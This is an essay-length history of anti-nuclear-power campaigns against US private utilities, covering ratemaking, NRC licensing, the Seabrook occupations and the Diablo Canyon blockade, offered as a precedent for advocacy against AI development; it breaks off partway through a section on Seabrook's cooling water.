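# Anti-nuclear-power campaigns against private utilities as a precedent for AI advocacy

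## Private utilities, their reactors and their regulators

From the late 1950s to the 1980s, private electric companies built most of the nuclear power stations in the United States, and a loose movement of residents, scientists, lawyers, pacifists and electricity customers tried to stop them. These companies, known as investor-owned utilities, had shareholders and supplied electricity as local monopolies at prices approved by a state commission. Their opponents occupied building sites, contested licences, persuaded local governments not to cooperate and fought the price rises meant to pay for the plants. Many of these opponents also campaigned against nuclear weapons, but not against the same adversary.

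People who want to halt the development of AI have looked mainly to the weapons campaigns. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), a supporter's article for *The Nation*, urged them to learn from the Nuclear Freeze, the American campaign of the early 1980s for a mutual US-Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Two months later, *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), a critic's article for *National Review*, drew on a Semafor report of 30 November and said that the most uncompromising opponents of AI had settled on the Freeze as their historical model. Both writers agree on which precedent the advocates have chosen. *Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented* (Capelouto, 2026) used newspaper archives to compare the AI debate with the one over nuclear power, while noting limits to the analogy.

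Private companies built most of the reactors, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons. The most capable AI models are also developed by private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Whether this makes the reactor campaigns a closer precedent for AI advocacy than the weapons campaigns depends a good deal on what a utility needed to build a reactor and who could refuse it.

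### How a utility earned its money

Economists call electricity supply a natural monopoly, because one company can serve a town with one set of wires more cheaply than several companies could with several. States generally let a single company serve each territory, obliged it to supply everyone there, and gave a public utility commission the power to set its prices. The customers who pay those prices are known as ratepayers. Since they cannot take their business elsewhere, the commission works out a price from the company's costs. The Regulatory Assistance Project, a non-profit organisation, gives the basic formula in *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018):

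*revenue requirement = (rate base × rate of return) + operating expenses*

Operating expenses, such as fuel, wages, taxes and depreciation, pass through to customers dollar for dollar. The profit comes from the first term. The rate base is roughly what the company has invested in long-lived equipment in service, minus the depreciation it has charged. The commission sets the rate of return, a percentage high enough to cover interest on the company's debt and to reward its shareholders. A company may still earn less than the set rate if its costs rise or its sales fall; NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, the manual of the state regulators' association, describes the return as "authorized (not guaranteed)".

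In January 1983, for example, the Pennsylvania commission allowed Duquesne Light, which served the Pittsburgh area, an overall return of 11.64 per cent on a rate base of nearly $1.8 billion, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). That return was about $210 million a year, roughly a quarter of the company's total permitted revenue of more than $800 million. The 11.64 per cent was an average over the company's sources of capital. Its debt cost 9.42 per cent, and the commission allowed its common shareholders 16.14 per cent.

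If Duquesne had then finished a $500 million reactor and the commission had added the whole sum to the rate base, the company would have collected a first-year return of $58 million on the reactor at the same rate. With depreciation spread evenly over thirty years, customers would also have paid back nearly $17 million of the original cost that year, reducing the next year's return to about $56 million. If the commission had refused to include the reactor, the company would have collected nothing for it. Had the company borrowed half the cost at 9.42 per cent, it would still have owed its lenders about $24 million a year in interest, which would have had to come out of the shareholders' earnings on everything else.

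The formula gave managers a reason to build. Savings on fuel went to customers, at least from the next price review onward, while an expensive new plant enlarged the sum on which the company earned a return. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson had described how a regulated firm gains by using more capital than it needs when its allowed return exceeds the true cost of capital. Reactors cost a great deal to build and comparatively little to fuel, so they suited such a firm well, provided the commission eventually let the construction cost into the rate base.

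Commissions applied two tests before they did so. The first was whether the plant was "used and useful", which generally meant that it was supplying service and that service would have been worse or more expensive without it. The second was whether the managers had acted prudently. Burns, Poling and colleagues (1985), in *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s*, a study for the National Regulatory Research Institute, insisted that only a decision can be prudent or imprudent, not a power station or a cost overrun. A commission began by presuming that the company had acted prudently. If someone produced evidence that raised a serious doubt, the commission asked whether the decision had been reasonable given what the managers knew, or could have known, at the time. It was not supposed to use hindsight. A company could therefore be prudent to start a reactor but imprudent not to cancel it five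 years later, once demand forecasts had changed.

For decades this review was little more than a formality. Burns and colleagues found, by one count, nine state cases that made significant use of the prudence test in the thirty years before 1974, and 42 in the next ten. The sums at risk also grew. Between 1967 and 1983 the unfinished construction on the books of private electric companies rose from 8 to 36 per cent of the net value of their plant, so a commission's refusal to pay for one large project could threaten a whole company. A prudence inquiry tended to work against the owner of a reactor that had run over budget, but when a reactor had been abandoned, it was usually the owner who pleaded prudence, and most commissions then let it recover most or all of the money.

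A utility that had acted prudently could still be barred from recovering its losses, as Duquesne was. The company had joined a venture in 1967 to build seven reactors, and in 1980 the partners cancelled four of them. The Pennsylvania commission found that they had acted reasonably throughout and let Duquesne recover its $35 million share from customers over ten years. But a month before that ruling, the state legislature had barred companies from charging for any plant until it was in use, and Pennsylvania's highest court held that the new law forbade recovery. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result. It noted that the loss would lower Duquesne's annual allowance by only 0.4 per cent and that nobody had argued that the company's finances were in danger, so the decision left open how a court would treat a loss large enough to ruin a utility. In 1985 the legislature partly reversed its position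 and let the commission allow such recovery again.

Under the traditional rules, a company earned no cash return on a plant during construction. It recorded its financing costs and added them to the rate base when the plant opened. Construction took many years, during which the company had to rely on its other revenues and new loans. Some commissions let companies charge customers for construction work in progress (CWIP), which became an election issue in New Hampshire.

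### Who decided what

The utility decided whether to build a reactor. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) that the federal regulator's readiness to license reactors could not compel a utility to build one. A utility that decided to build then needed consent from several bodies, which answered to different people and considered different issues.

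The federal government regulated reactor safety. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors until 1975, when the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. A company went through the licensing process twice. It first applied for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary design and a study of the site. The regulator's staff and an independent committee of experts reviewed the application, and a licensing board held a public hearing, which the law required even if nobody objected. Years later, when the plant was nearly complete and its design was final, the company applied for an operating licence, and the board held a second hearing if someone with an affected interest asked for one.

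The gap between the two steps was risky for the company because it had already spent most of the money by the time it learned whether it could run the reactor. The U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in 1961 that a utility's investment should play no part in licensing decisions. The NRC also did not consider whether the reactor made economic sense. In 1982 it stopped reviewing whether applicants could afford to build and run their plants, reasoning that a company's finances concerned it only where they affected health and safety.

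The states decided whether their residents needed more electricity, what kind of plant should supply it, how the company could use the land and what customers would pay. The 1983 case tested how far these powers went. In 1976 California had stopped certifying new reactors until a state commission found that there was a proven, federally approved way to dispose permanently of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. They lost because the Court accepted California's explanation that it was worried about cost, since reactors with nowhere to send their waste might have to shut down, which made them a poor investment. A state ban openly based on fear of radiation would have intruded on federal authority. Opponents who cared mainly about accidents therefore had good reason to talk about prices and land use when they went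 to a state government.

Consumer and environmental groups could also ask a commission to admit them as parties to price hearings. Once admitted, they could demand documents from the company and question its witnesses. A 1978 federal law gave customers of large utilities a right to take part when certain pricing questions came up.

Lenders and investors supplied the capital. *Electricity Regulation in the US* estimates that a typical American utility raises between 40 and 60 per cent of its money as debt, and in the early 1980s utilities paid 12 per cent or more on long-term borrowing. Planning and building a reactor in California took 12 to 14 years, according to the trial court in the 1983 case, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before it even filed a notice that it intended to apply. A bank or bondholder who financed such a project was betting that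 the NRC would license the plant and that the state commission would make customers pay for it, though neither had promised to do so.

### Federal promotion and the liability cap

The federal government was involved in the nuclear power industry from the start. Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to build and own reactors under licence. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating the new industry, and critics attacked this dual role until Congress split the agency. The commission paid for research, helped finance demonstration reactors and waived charges for the fuel, which the government owned until 1964.

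The most valuable government help may have been the cap on accident liability that Congress set in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers would not cover a catastrophe in full, and manufacturers and utilities would not go ahead without coverage. The act limited total liability for a single accident to $560 million, with private insurers covering the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million. Amendments in 1975 began to replace the government's share with a levy on all reactor owners. Opponents challenged the cap as unfair to potential victims, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978.

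The Act protected shareholders and lenders from most of the loss that opponents of nuclear power feared most. It did not protect them from losses on reactors that cost too much, opened too late or never opened, and campaigners learned to threaten losses of this kind.

Unlike the utilities' reactors, nuclear weapons were a government project. The president approved the size of the stockpile, Congress voted the money, and a federal agency owned the factories. Companies such as Du Pont and Union Carbide ran some of these plants under contract, with public money and the government as their only customer. No company had to raise the price of electricity to pay for a warhead, apply to an outside regulator for a licence to finish it, or persuade a bank that it would earn a return. Campaigners who wanted to stop production had to change government policy, and because the Freeze was to be mutual,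 both the American and Soviet governments had to agree to it.

### From local disputes to the end of new orders

The first disputes were over particular sites. In 1958 Pacific Gas & Electric announced a power station at Bodega Head, on the coast north of San Francisco, close to the San Andreas fault. Residents and conservationists fought it until the company gave up in 1964. The same year, Consolidated Edison withdrew a plan for a reactor in Queens, New York City. Few of these early opponents objected to nuclear power as such. But in the early 1970s, national environmental groups and dissenting scientists began to challenge the safety of reactors in general. In 1974 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader gathered many of them at a conference in Washington.

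A mass movement followed, beginning in 1976. That year voters in seven states, starting with California, rejected ballot measures to restrict nuclear power. That summer activists in New England founded the Clamshell Alliance to stop the Seabrook station in New Hampshire, and its occupations of the site became the model for groups elsewhere. The Abalone Alliance used the same methods against Pacific Gas & Electric's Diablo Canyon plant in California. At Midland, Michigan, opponents relied mostly on the licensing hearings. On Long Island, the dispute over the Shoreham reactor began in hearings, but its outcome came to depend on whether the county would help plan an evacuation.

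On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The accident turned a movement with regional strongholds into a national one, and in September nearly 200,000 people attended a rally against nuclear power in New York. The NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for some months and then tightened its rules, including those on emergency planning.

By then American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. They had ordered about 40 in 1973, the peak year, but only four in 1975 and two in 1978. They then ordered none for about thirty years, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978. The collapse in orders began before the Clamshell Alliance existed and was nearly complete before Three Mile Island. In the 1980s campaigners were left to fight over many half-built plants, including Seabrook and Shoreham, whose owners had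 borrowed heavily and did not yet have permission to run them.

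## Occupying a building site: the Clamshell Alliance at Seabrook

Opponents had fought the Seabrook station in hearings for years before anyone tried to occupy it. Public Service Company of New Hampshire (PSNH), a small utility, wanted to build two reactors beside a salt marsh on the coast just north of Massachusetts. In the spring of 1976 the town of Seabrook voted against the plant by 768 to 632, but the state's governor, Meldrim Thomson, dismissed the vote as an opinion without legal force. A federal licensing board approved the construction permit on 29 June. Within weeks, some opponents had founded the Clamshell Alliance and announced that they would stop construction by occupying the site.

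### What counts as an occupation

In a site occupation, people enter a building site unlawfully but nonviolently and mean to stay until someone removes them. At a lawful rally, the authorities have agreed to the crowd's presence and know when it will leave. In a symbolic arrest, protesters break the law to make a point and expect the police to take them away, so they don't need to hold the site. Sabotage stops work by damaging equipment, and most saboteurs try not to get caught. How quickly the police act can determine whether a protest becomes an occupation or a symbolic arrest.

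The Clamshell Alliance's model was the occupation of a reactor site at Wyhl, in West Germany. *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (Downey 1986), a study based on fieldwork inside the alliance, reports that about 28,000 protesters forced their way onto the site in 1975 and held it for more than a year, until the authorities abandoned the plant.

The movement's best-known American precedent took place in Montague, Massachusetts, where Northeast Utilities had put up a 500-foot tower to collect weather data for two planned reactors. On 22 February 1974 Sam Lovejoy, a 28-year-old organic farmer, brought the tower down with a crowbar and turned himself in to the police. *Clam Magic* (Giordano 2014), an oral history by a former participant, describes how Lovejoy defended himself in court, calling scientists to testify about radiation and the historian Howard Zinn to testify about civil disobedience.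 The judge directed the jury to acquit him of malicious destruction, on what Downey calls a technicality.

Lovejoy destroyed a company's property and did not stay on the land, so by the definitions above he committed sabotage. But he hurt nobody, signed his name to the act and used the trial to argue his case in public, as people do in civil disobedience. The activists who went on to Seabrook also acted openly, but they mostly avoided damaging property. In January 1976 a New Hampshire man, Ron Rieck, climbed the weather tower at Seabrook and sat there for 36 hours rather than toppling it.

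Northeast Utilities postponed the Montague plant indefinitely in 1976. Giordano gives much of the credit to a local campaign against the higher electricity prices that would have paid for the plant. Montague therefore does not clearly show that direct action alone had beaten a utility.

### From 18 arrests to 1,414

On 1 August 1976, 18 New Hampshire residents walked down a railway line onto the Seabrook site while about 500 supporters cheered. Several carried saplings to replant the marsh, which PSNH had begun to bulldoze. They refused to leave and went limp when the police arrested them. Three weeks later the alliance opened the action to the rest of New England, and police arrested 180 people and held them overnight in a National Guard armory. Guy Chichester, a carpenter and co-founder, had told a public meeting, "If they arrest 20, we'll come back with 200." The alliance had resolved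 to multiply its numbers by ten each time, so 2,000 people were to follow.

Such numbers had a practical purpose, which Lovejoy explained in a newspaper interview that Jenness (1978), an official of the Socialist Workers Party, later circulated with a critique. The aim was to find out how many people it would take before the police could no longer arrest them all. At that point the protesters would have the site, and construction would stop.

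About 2,000 people arrived on Saturday, 30 April 1977. Some 300 state troopers stood along the fence but let them in. The occupiers pitched tents on a dirt car park beside the fenced compound, dug latrines and held meetings. On Sunday, Thomson ordered them out. Hundreds had already gone home to their jobs, and the police arrested the 1,414 who remained.

Thomson insisted on bail of $500 each, and most of the prisoners refused to pay it. The county jails could not hold them all, so the state also used five National Guard armories. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Disobedience at Seabrook* counted 880 still in custody about a week after the arrests. The authorities released the last 550 or so without bail on 13 May. This tactic, known as bail solidarity, forced the state to feed and guard hundreds of people. It worked because enough of them were able to stay in custody, though some lost jobs. Marcuse,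 one of the first occupiers in court, recalls in *Seabrook, NH Nuclear Plant Occupation Page* that his university would not let a convicted student retake missed exams, and he received his diploma a year late.

### How the alliance organised an occupation

Everyone who wanted to join an occupation first had to complete a training session of five to seven hours. Two organisers from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body, designed the programme. Veterans of the 1976 arrests taught it in pairs, one man and one woman, to groups of 15 to 20. Trainees acted out the arrest, with some playing the police, and practised staying calm and talking to the officers.

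Each training group then became an affinity group, the basic unit of the action. Its members travelled, camped and faced arrest together, and carried food and medical supplies for up to four days. The Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook* lists the jobs within a group: a medic, a press contact, a lookout for disrupters, a supporter who stayed outside to arrange food or legal help, and a "spoke". The spoke took the group's view to a Decision-Making Body, where delegates from all the groups decided what to do next. This let strangers respond to events together without a commander whom the police could remove. After the arrests split up many affinity groups, the prisoners formed new ones in the armories.

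The alliance followed the same principle between actions. Local groups debated proposals and sent spokespersons to a monthly Coordinating Committee, which could not overrule them. Larger questions went to congresses of the whole alliance. Every level decided by consensus. Members with milder doubts could register a reservation or stand aside, but a single member with a serious objection of principle could block a decision for the whole alliance. Because every proposal had to go back to the local groups, an alliance-wide decision took at least two months, by Downey's account.

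The alliance also gave its plans for the 1977 occupation to the state police, the National Guard and PSNH in advance, although it withheld the exact routes and the locations of the farms where occupiers would camp. Thomson and the state's largest newspaper were warning that the alliance had secret, violent plans. Organisers went to see Thomson and asked for any information he had about people planning violence, and he offered none. Openness made it harder to portray the occupiers as a threat and gave the police less cause to panic, but it also made the activists easy to watch. By the spring of 1978, according to the Clamshell Alliance's *Taking Direct Action*, PSNH was tapping activists' home telephones and the state police were photographing people who came to committee meetings.

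### The rally that split the alliance

The alliance set its next occupation for 24 June 1978 and hoped for 18,000 people. More than 5,000 had completed the training by May. But PSNH had now put tall fences around the site, so occupiers would have to cut their way in or stop at the gate. Those who wanted to cut the fences argued that a serious occupation, like the one at Wyhl, needed access to the construction area. Others replied that cutting the fences would destroy property, provoke the police and frighten the neighbours.

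A few weeks before the date, the state's attorney general, Tom Rath, persuaded Thomson to offer the alliance a lawful three-day rally on land at the site. Rath knew that the alliance was divided and slow to make decisions. The alliance replied with conditions that included an immediate end to construction, which the state and the press took as a refusal. Meanwhile, several residents who had promised the occupiers fields to camp in withdrew their permission because they feared violence from the police, the occupiers or both. This left thousands of people who were due to arrive with nowhere to stay.

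The Coordinating Committee accepted the rally without going back to the local groups. It used an emergency procedure that the alliance had adopted that spring in case the police arrested the committee. Some 20,000 people came, most of them for the public day on Sunday, and everyone left peacefully. Thomson's pro-nuclear clambake the same day drew about 1,000.

By most measures it was the alliance's largest success, but it wrecked the organisation. Members accused the committee of elitism and of subverting the process, and some hinted that it contained police agents. Many saw consensus as one of the alliance's purposes, as well as a way of running it, because they believed industry and government had imposed nuclear power on people without their consent. To them, the committee seemed to be doing the same when it overrode members to keep the neighbours' support. The committee's defenders could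 point out that waiting for consensus would have meant missing the deadline, so Rath had found a weakness in the alliance's rules that didn't depend on how much support it had.

A congress in January 1979 passed none of the 55 proposals before it. In March about 150 members met for a weekend in Worcester, Massachusetts, and agreed by consensus that a 90 per cent majority could settle a deadlock. In June they deadlocked again over a plan to cut the fences and wear helmets and gas masks, and neither side had 90 per cent. The plan's supporters left to form the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which made decisions by a 75 per cent majority.

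The coalition tried twice to occupy the site. In October 1979 between 2,000 and 3,000 people, depending on the account, tried to breach the fences, and about 400 police drove them off with water cannon, tear gas and clubs. In May 1980 a crowd of 1,500 to 1,800 also failed, against about 900 police and National Guardsmen. Both the coalition and the New England-wide alliance had stopped functioning by early 1982, but local Clamshell groups continued. In June 1989, as PSNH's partners sought an operating licence, more than 1,000 people used ladders to climb over the fence.

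### Physical delay and public cost

Occupation failed to stop construction. Even the 1977 action took place over a weekend, in a car park outside the compound. The Sun Journal reported that Thomson ordered the occupiers off on the Sunday to avoid a confrontation with construction workers due back on Monday. Later attempts hardly got past the fence, and a blockade in March 1979, at which police arrested about 170 people, did not stop the delivery of a reactor vessel. Seabrook's only finished reactor opened in 1990, eleven years late, but the delay had other causes, including a licensing dispute over its cooling water and the builder's lack of money. In March 1980 high interest rates forced PSNH to lay off 2,500 construction workers, a far greater disruption than any occupation had caused.

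Many members of the alliance came to think that 1977 had been a fluke. Downey reports that they believed the occupation had worked only because the state made two mistakes, letting the occupiers onto the site and then setting high bail. A better-prepared governor could have closed the gate or released everyone the next morning. From 1978 onward the authorities avoided both mistakes, and the alliance had no way to make the state repeat them.

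The protests cost the state money, but this was hard to turn into pressure on PSNH. A participant's recollection in Common Dreams (2007) put the cost of the 1977 detentions at tens of thousands of dollars a day, which would come to several hundred thousand over the thirteen days. The expense helped to free the prisoners, and Rath offered a rally to avoid another round of mass arrests. In May 1980, keeping the protesters out cost as much as $750,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook anti-nuclear protest*, while the state had authorised $177,000.

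PSNH's reactors were by then expected to cost $3.1 billion, so even the higher figure for policing was only about 0.025 per cent of that, and the public paid much of it. Stopping work would have hurt the owners far more. A company that had borrowed $1 billion at 12 per cent, a typical rate for utilities at the time, would have owed about $330,000 in interest for each day of delay. Three lost days would have cost it more than the entire weekend's policing. The occupiers were right that time on the site was valuable, but they never held it for long enough.

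### Publicity, local opinion and recruitment

Occupation did much better at attracting attention. The Crimson, writing while hundreds were still held in the armories, counted the confrontation and the public interest in it as successes in themselves. The story lasted two weeks and gave reporters far more material than a one-night arrest would have, including a hostile governor and prisoners who held talent shows judged by their guards.

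It is less certain whether the attention changed minds near the plant. The best evidence is a telephone survey reported in *Nonviolent Protest and Third Party Public Opinion* (Katz and Hunt, 1984). In the two weeks after the 1978 rally, interviewers called a random sample of 242 homes in the area and obtained 144 interviews. Of the respondents, 38 per cent opposed the plant, 28.5 per cent favoured it and about a third were neutral. About 83 per cent called the alliance's recent actions mostly peaceful, and about three-quarters agreed that it had a legitimate grievance. Forty-two per cent agreed that the actions had made local people more opposed to the plant, while 26 per cent disagreed.

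Katz and Hunt concluded that the protest had influenced local opinion, but their data support a weaker claim. They had no survey from before the rally, so they could not measure change, and people who already disliked the plant were presumably readier to see the protest as legitimate. A third of the households refused to take part. Six of the seven places the study names as sources of telephone numbers were in Massachusetts, whose residents could not vote for New Hampshire's governor. Above all, the respondents had just watched a lawful, orderly rally, so their approval is weak evidence of how they would have judged 5,000 people cutting through a fence. Landowners withdrew their fields, which suggests that the respondents might have disapproved.

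The clearest gains were in recruitment. Downey counted about three dozen similar alliances that formed within a year of the 1977 arrests, under names such as Abalone, Catfish and Palmetto. The training and the affinity groups also outlived the campaign. Piazza and Perretti (2019), in *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism*, judged that the Seabrook protests failed to stop the plant but gave campaigners on other issues a model for large-scale direct action. They cite ACT UP, the AIDS activist group, which used a version of that model to take over the Food and Drug Administration's headquarters in 1988. These gains do not show how far the new groups affected nuclear power nationally.

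At Seabrook itself, recruitment declined. The alliance had grown by promising that each occupation would be bigger and come closer to stopping the plant. When it called off the 1978 action, it lost the people who had believed that promise, and the coalition's violent encounters with the police then put off many of the rest. A rally in June 1979, less than three months after the Three Mile Island accident, drew only several hundred people and left the alliance in debt.

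### Critics on the left and in the press

Some of the sharpest criticism of the occupations came from people who also wanted to close the reactors. Jenness wrote in January 1978 that occupations were a poor way to build a mass movement because far more people would march legally than would risk arrest. He also thought the occupiers were much too weak to hold a site against the state. The Socialist Workers Party wanted the movement to make demands of the national government and eventually to march on Washington. Lovejoy, whose formula was "Take the site, take the nuke", disagreed. In the interview that Jenness circulated, he argued that a national organisation would drift towards demonstrations in capital cities while the reactors went up.

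The legal rally of 1978 bore Jenness out on numbers, since it drew 20,000 people and only about 5,000 had trained for the occupation. But it did not interrupt construction either. Lovejoy had a better argument about where protesters should come from. He warned that if people from Ohio occupied a plant in Oregon, its owner could wait for them to go home and then have the rest arrested, whereas local police would find it hard to arrest their own neighbours. The alliance had limited its first occupation to New Hampshire residents as an act of solidarity with the people of the coast. By 1978 it was expecting people from as far away as Vancouver, but local residents backed out.

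Press coverage grew more critical as the crowds shrank. The Christian Science Monitor called the May 1980 attempt a "costly weekend of futility". Rick Golden of the coalition told the paper that the group had taken "another giant step" towards a direct-action movement, but Eric Ferscht of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group in Washington, doubted that most local groups regarded such actions as decisive. The Monitor added that both sides in the nuclear debate saw finance as the biggest factor. A PSNH spokesman admitted that the company worried more about paying for construction than about demonstrators. PSNH had an interest in playing down the protests, but its layoffs that spring made the remark believable.

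### Diablo Canyon, 1981

California's Abalone Alliance borrowed the Clamshell's methods for a much larger action, against a plant that was already built. Pacific Gas & Electric had begun building Diablo Canyon in the 1960s on the coast near San Luis Obispo, and geologists later identified an earthquake fault about three miles away. In September 1981 the company was about to receive a licence to load fuel and test the first reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power. The alliance's organisers had spent nearly two years planning a blockade to keep workers out.

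Pacific Gas & Electric publicly predicted 40,000 to 60,000 blockaders, according to *The Diablo blockade* (1981), a report in the alliance's own newspaper, and the county used the forecast to obtain 500 National Guard troops. At its peak, the blockade had about 2,000 people. They approached by road, over the hills and by sea. The police made about 1,900 arrests in two weeks, more than at Seabrook. The NRC still granted the licence on 21 September.

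The blockade ended a week later. A company spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor (*Diablo Canyon blockade*) that the protesters had had "absolutely no effect" on preparations for testing. Organisers said they had at least drawn attention to nuclear power. A coalition of citizens' groups sued the Abalone Alliance for the estimated $1 million that the authorities had spent on policing. *Standing Up to El Diablo* (CounterPunch, 2003), by someone who had set out to join the action, argues that its organisers put too much faith in asking politely.

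On the day the blockade ended, Pacific Gas & Electric announced that it had found a serious mistake in the plant's earthquake bracing. The two reactor buildings were mirror images of each other, and engineers had used the wrong building's diagram when they designed the bracing for certain pipes in the first one, including some in the emergency cooling system. The company halted fuel loading and expected repairs to take about a month. But further checks turned up more errors and a failure to control the design information that passed between the company and an outside consultant. On 19 November the NRC suspended the plant's licence. The Economist's *Nuclear reactor's licence suspended after faults found* noted that the NRC had never suspended one before. The plant did not start up until 1984.

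According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order Suspending License* (1981), the company detected the first error while answering a special request for information from the NRC. A junior analyst found it, and nothing in the order connects the discovery with the blockade, although the two were close in time. The blockade had brought reporters to San Luis Obispo and put earthquake safety in the news, which may have made the mistake harder to play down. This plausibly added to the company's embarrassment, and perhaps to the NRC's severity, but nobody has shown that the delay depended on the blockade.

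Richard Frishman, a lawyer who defended the blockaders in court, was no more confident. He told Pacific Standard in *The No Nukes That Turned to Slow Nukes* (2011) that he liked to think the protests had added to the political pressure against new reactors, but did not believe they had directly affected policy. Opponents who had become formal parties to the licensing case had a more definite role. The NRC's order gave them and the governor of California 15 days to comment before it would approve the firms that were to recheck the plant's design or the firms' plan for doing so.

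## Contesting a reactor's licences

In a licensing intervention, opponents of a reactor became formal parties to the hearings on its permit or licence and tried to block, change or delay the plant. An official can ignore a lobbyist, but a licensing board had to rule on the issues it had accepted from an intervener. Intervention also differed from an ordinary lawsuit, in which someone asks a court to remedy a wrong. In a licensing hearing, the company was asking for permission, so it carried the burden of proof, and the regulator's own board decided. Courts became involved only afterwards, to check whether the regulator had obeyed the law.

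### From contention to appeal

Anyone whose interests a reactor might affect could ask to intervene, including neighbours, organisations and state governments. When Consumers Power applied in 1969 to build two reactors at Midland, Michigan, two sets of interveners opposed it, one made up of six local residents and the other of environmental groups and the United Automobile Workers, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978).

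Interveners had to state their objections as contentions, specific claims for the board to decide. The larger Midland group submitted 119 on the environment alone. It also sent more than 300 written questions to the committee of experts that had reviewed the reactors' safety, but the board refused to make the committee answer. To raise a new subject, such as whether customers could save enough electricity to make the plant unnecessary, interveners had to offer enough evidence to persuade reasonable people to inquire further.

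One dispute at Seabrook was over how close the reactors were to the beach. *New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), an opinion of the federal appeals court in Boston reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter, describes it. Federal rules required a thinly populated zone around a reactor, and the nearest densely populated centre of about 25,000 people had to be at least one and a third times as far away as the zone's edge. PSNH's zone had a radius of 1.5 miles, so the centre had to be at least 2 miles away. The licensing board treated Portsmouth, 12 miles away, as the nearest centre. Interveners argued that the board should have counted the nearby towns and the beach, where up to 37,000 people might gather on a summer day. On appeal they won the argument about the beach, which began only 1.67 miles from the reactors, so the zone could extend no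 more than 1.25 miles. But the plant's design already met the radiation limits at that distance, and PSNH kept its permits.

Three-member boards heard these cases, and the NRC's staff took part as a separate party. Before granting a construction permit, a board needed reasonable assurance that the company could build and run the plant without undue risk. It also had to find that the plant's benefits outweighed its environmental harm. The losing side could go to an Appeal Board within the NRC and then ask the commissioners for a review, which they could decline. After the agency's final decision, the losing side could go to a federal court of appeals.

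PSNH applied for its permits in March 1973, and the licensing board granted them by a divided vote in June 1976. Construction began the next month, because an appeal did not automatically stop work. The court in Boston dismissed the challenges to the permits in August 1978.

### Three court decisions

Until 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission kept most environmental questions out of its hearings. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, but the commission's rules still barred parties from raising any problem of water quality and left those problems to other agencies. A citizens' committee challenged the rules over a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the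 commission had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm, case by case, and could not sit back "like an umpire" and settle only what others chose to dispute. According to Resources (1971), the commission had until recently evaluated only radiation and now had to consider a broad range of "conventional" effects as well.

The ruling came on the last day of Midland's first hearings, where the board had refused to consider most environmental issues. The commission then had to review the plant's environmental effects, and the board held further hearings in 1972. The ruling also gave interveners elsewhere new grounds for objection and new chances to catch the regulator skipping a required step.

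In April 1978 the Supreme Court made such omissions harder to exploit. The appeals court in Washington had thrown out a federal rule on nuclear waste because it thought the regulator's procedures, which had not let opponents cross-examine witnesses, were inadequate. It had also sent the Vermont Yankee plant's operating licence and Midland's construction permit back for reconsideration. The justices reversed these decisions by 7 to 0. They held that, except in extremely rare circumstances, courts may not make an agency add to the rule-making procedures that Congress requires. They also criticised Midland's interveners for raising energy conservation, offering no evidence on it and then staying away from the later hearings. Interveners could still win in court if the regulator had broken a statute or lacked evidence for its decision.

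The opinion left the larger choice about nuclear energy to Congress and the states. Five years later, the California case confirmed that a state could refuse new reactors because of their cost, but not because of their dangers. The unanimous decision surprised many observers, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983). A law-journal article, *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*, objected that the ruling might let states interfere where there was a substantial federal interest.

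Opponents did much better when they presented nuclear waste as a cost than as a hazard. In licensing cases, the regulator applied a general rule that set fixed values for the waste's environmental effects in every plant's assessment. The Supreme Court accepted that approach in 1983, so interveners could not reopen the question plant by plant. California's legislators treated the waste as a financial risk, and their ban survived.

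The NRC was a poor place to challenge a utility's finances. At Seabrook, interveners said that PSNH could not afford the plant. The company had to raise about twice the value of its existing assets, and Moody's had cut its bonds to the lowest rating of any utility under the NRC's jurisdiction. The NRC still found reasonable assurance that PSNH would get the money, partly because it expected New Hampshire's utility commission to set favourable prices. The court in Boston deferred to that finding. But the NRC could not make the state commission set such prices, so opponents who lost on this point in licensing could try again when PSNH asked the commission for higher prices.

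### Seabrook's cooling water

PSNH planned to cool its reactors by drawing about 1.2 billion gallons of seawater a day through a tunnel and returning it to the ocean 39°F warmer. Cooling towers, the usual alternative, might have cost more than $60 million. The Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, a local group, had found an expert who warned that the intake would destroy billions of clam larvae. The Clamshell Alliance took its name from the threat to the clams.

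The league's lawyer, Robert Backus, came to expect little from the NRC. In a memoir on the Clamshell Alliance's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League* page, he compares fighting a licence there to protesting against gambling before the Las Vegas city council. Another opposition lawyer, Tony Roisman, had argued that it was worth trying anyway, because the Nixon administration was talking of a thousand reactors by 2000 and the NRC would have to refuse at least one to keep any credibility. Seabrook seemed the obvious candidate because it was right behind a crowded beach. But PSNH also needed a permit for its cooling system from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Backus thought an agency with "environmental" in its name would be a better prospect.

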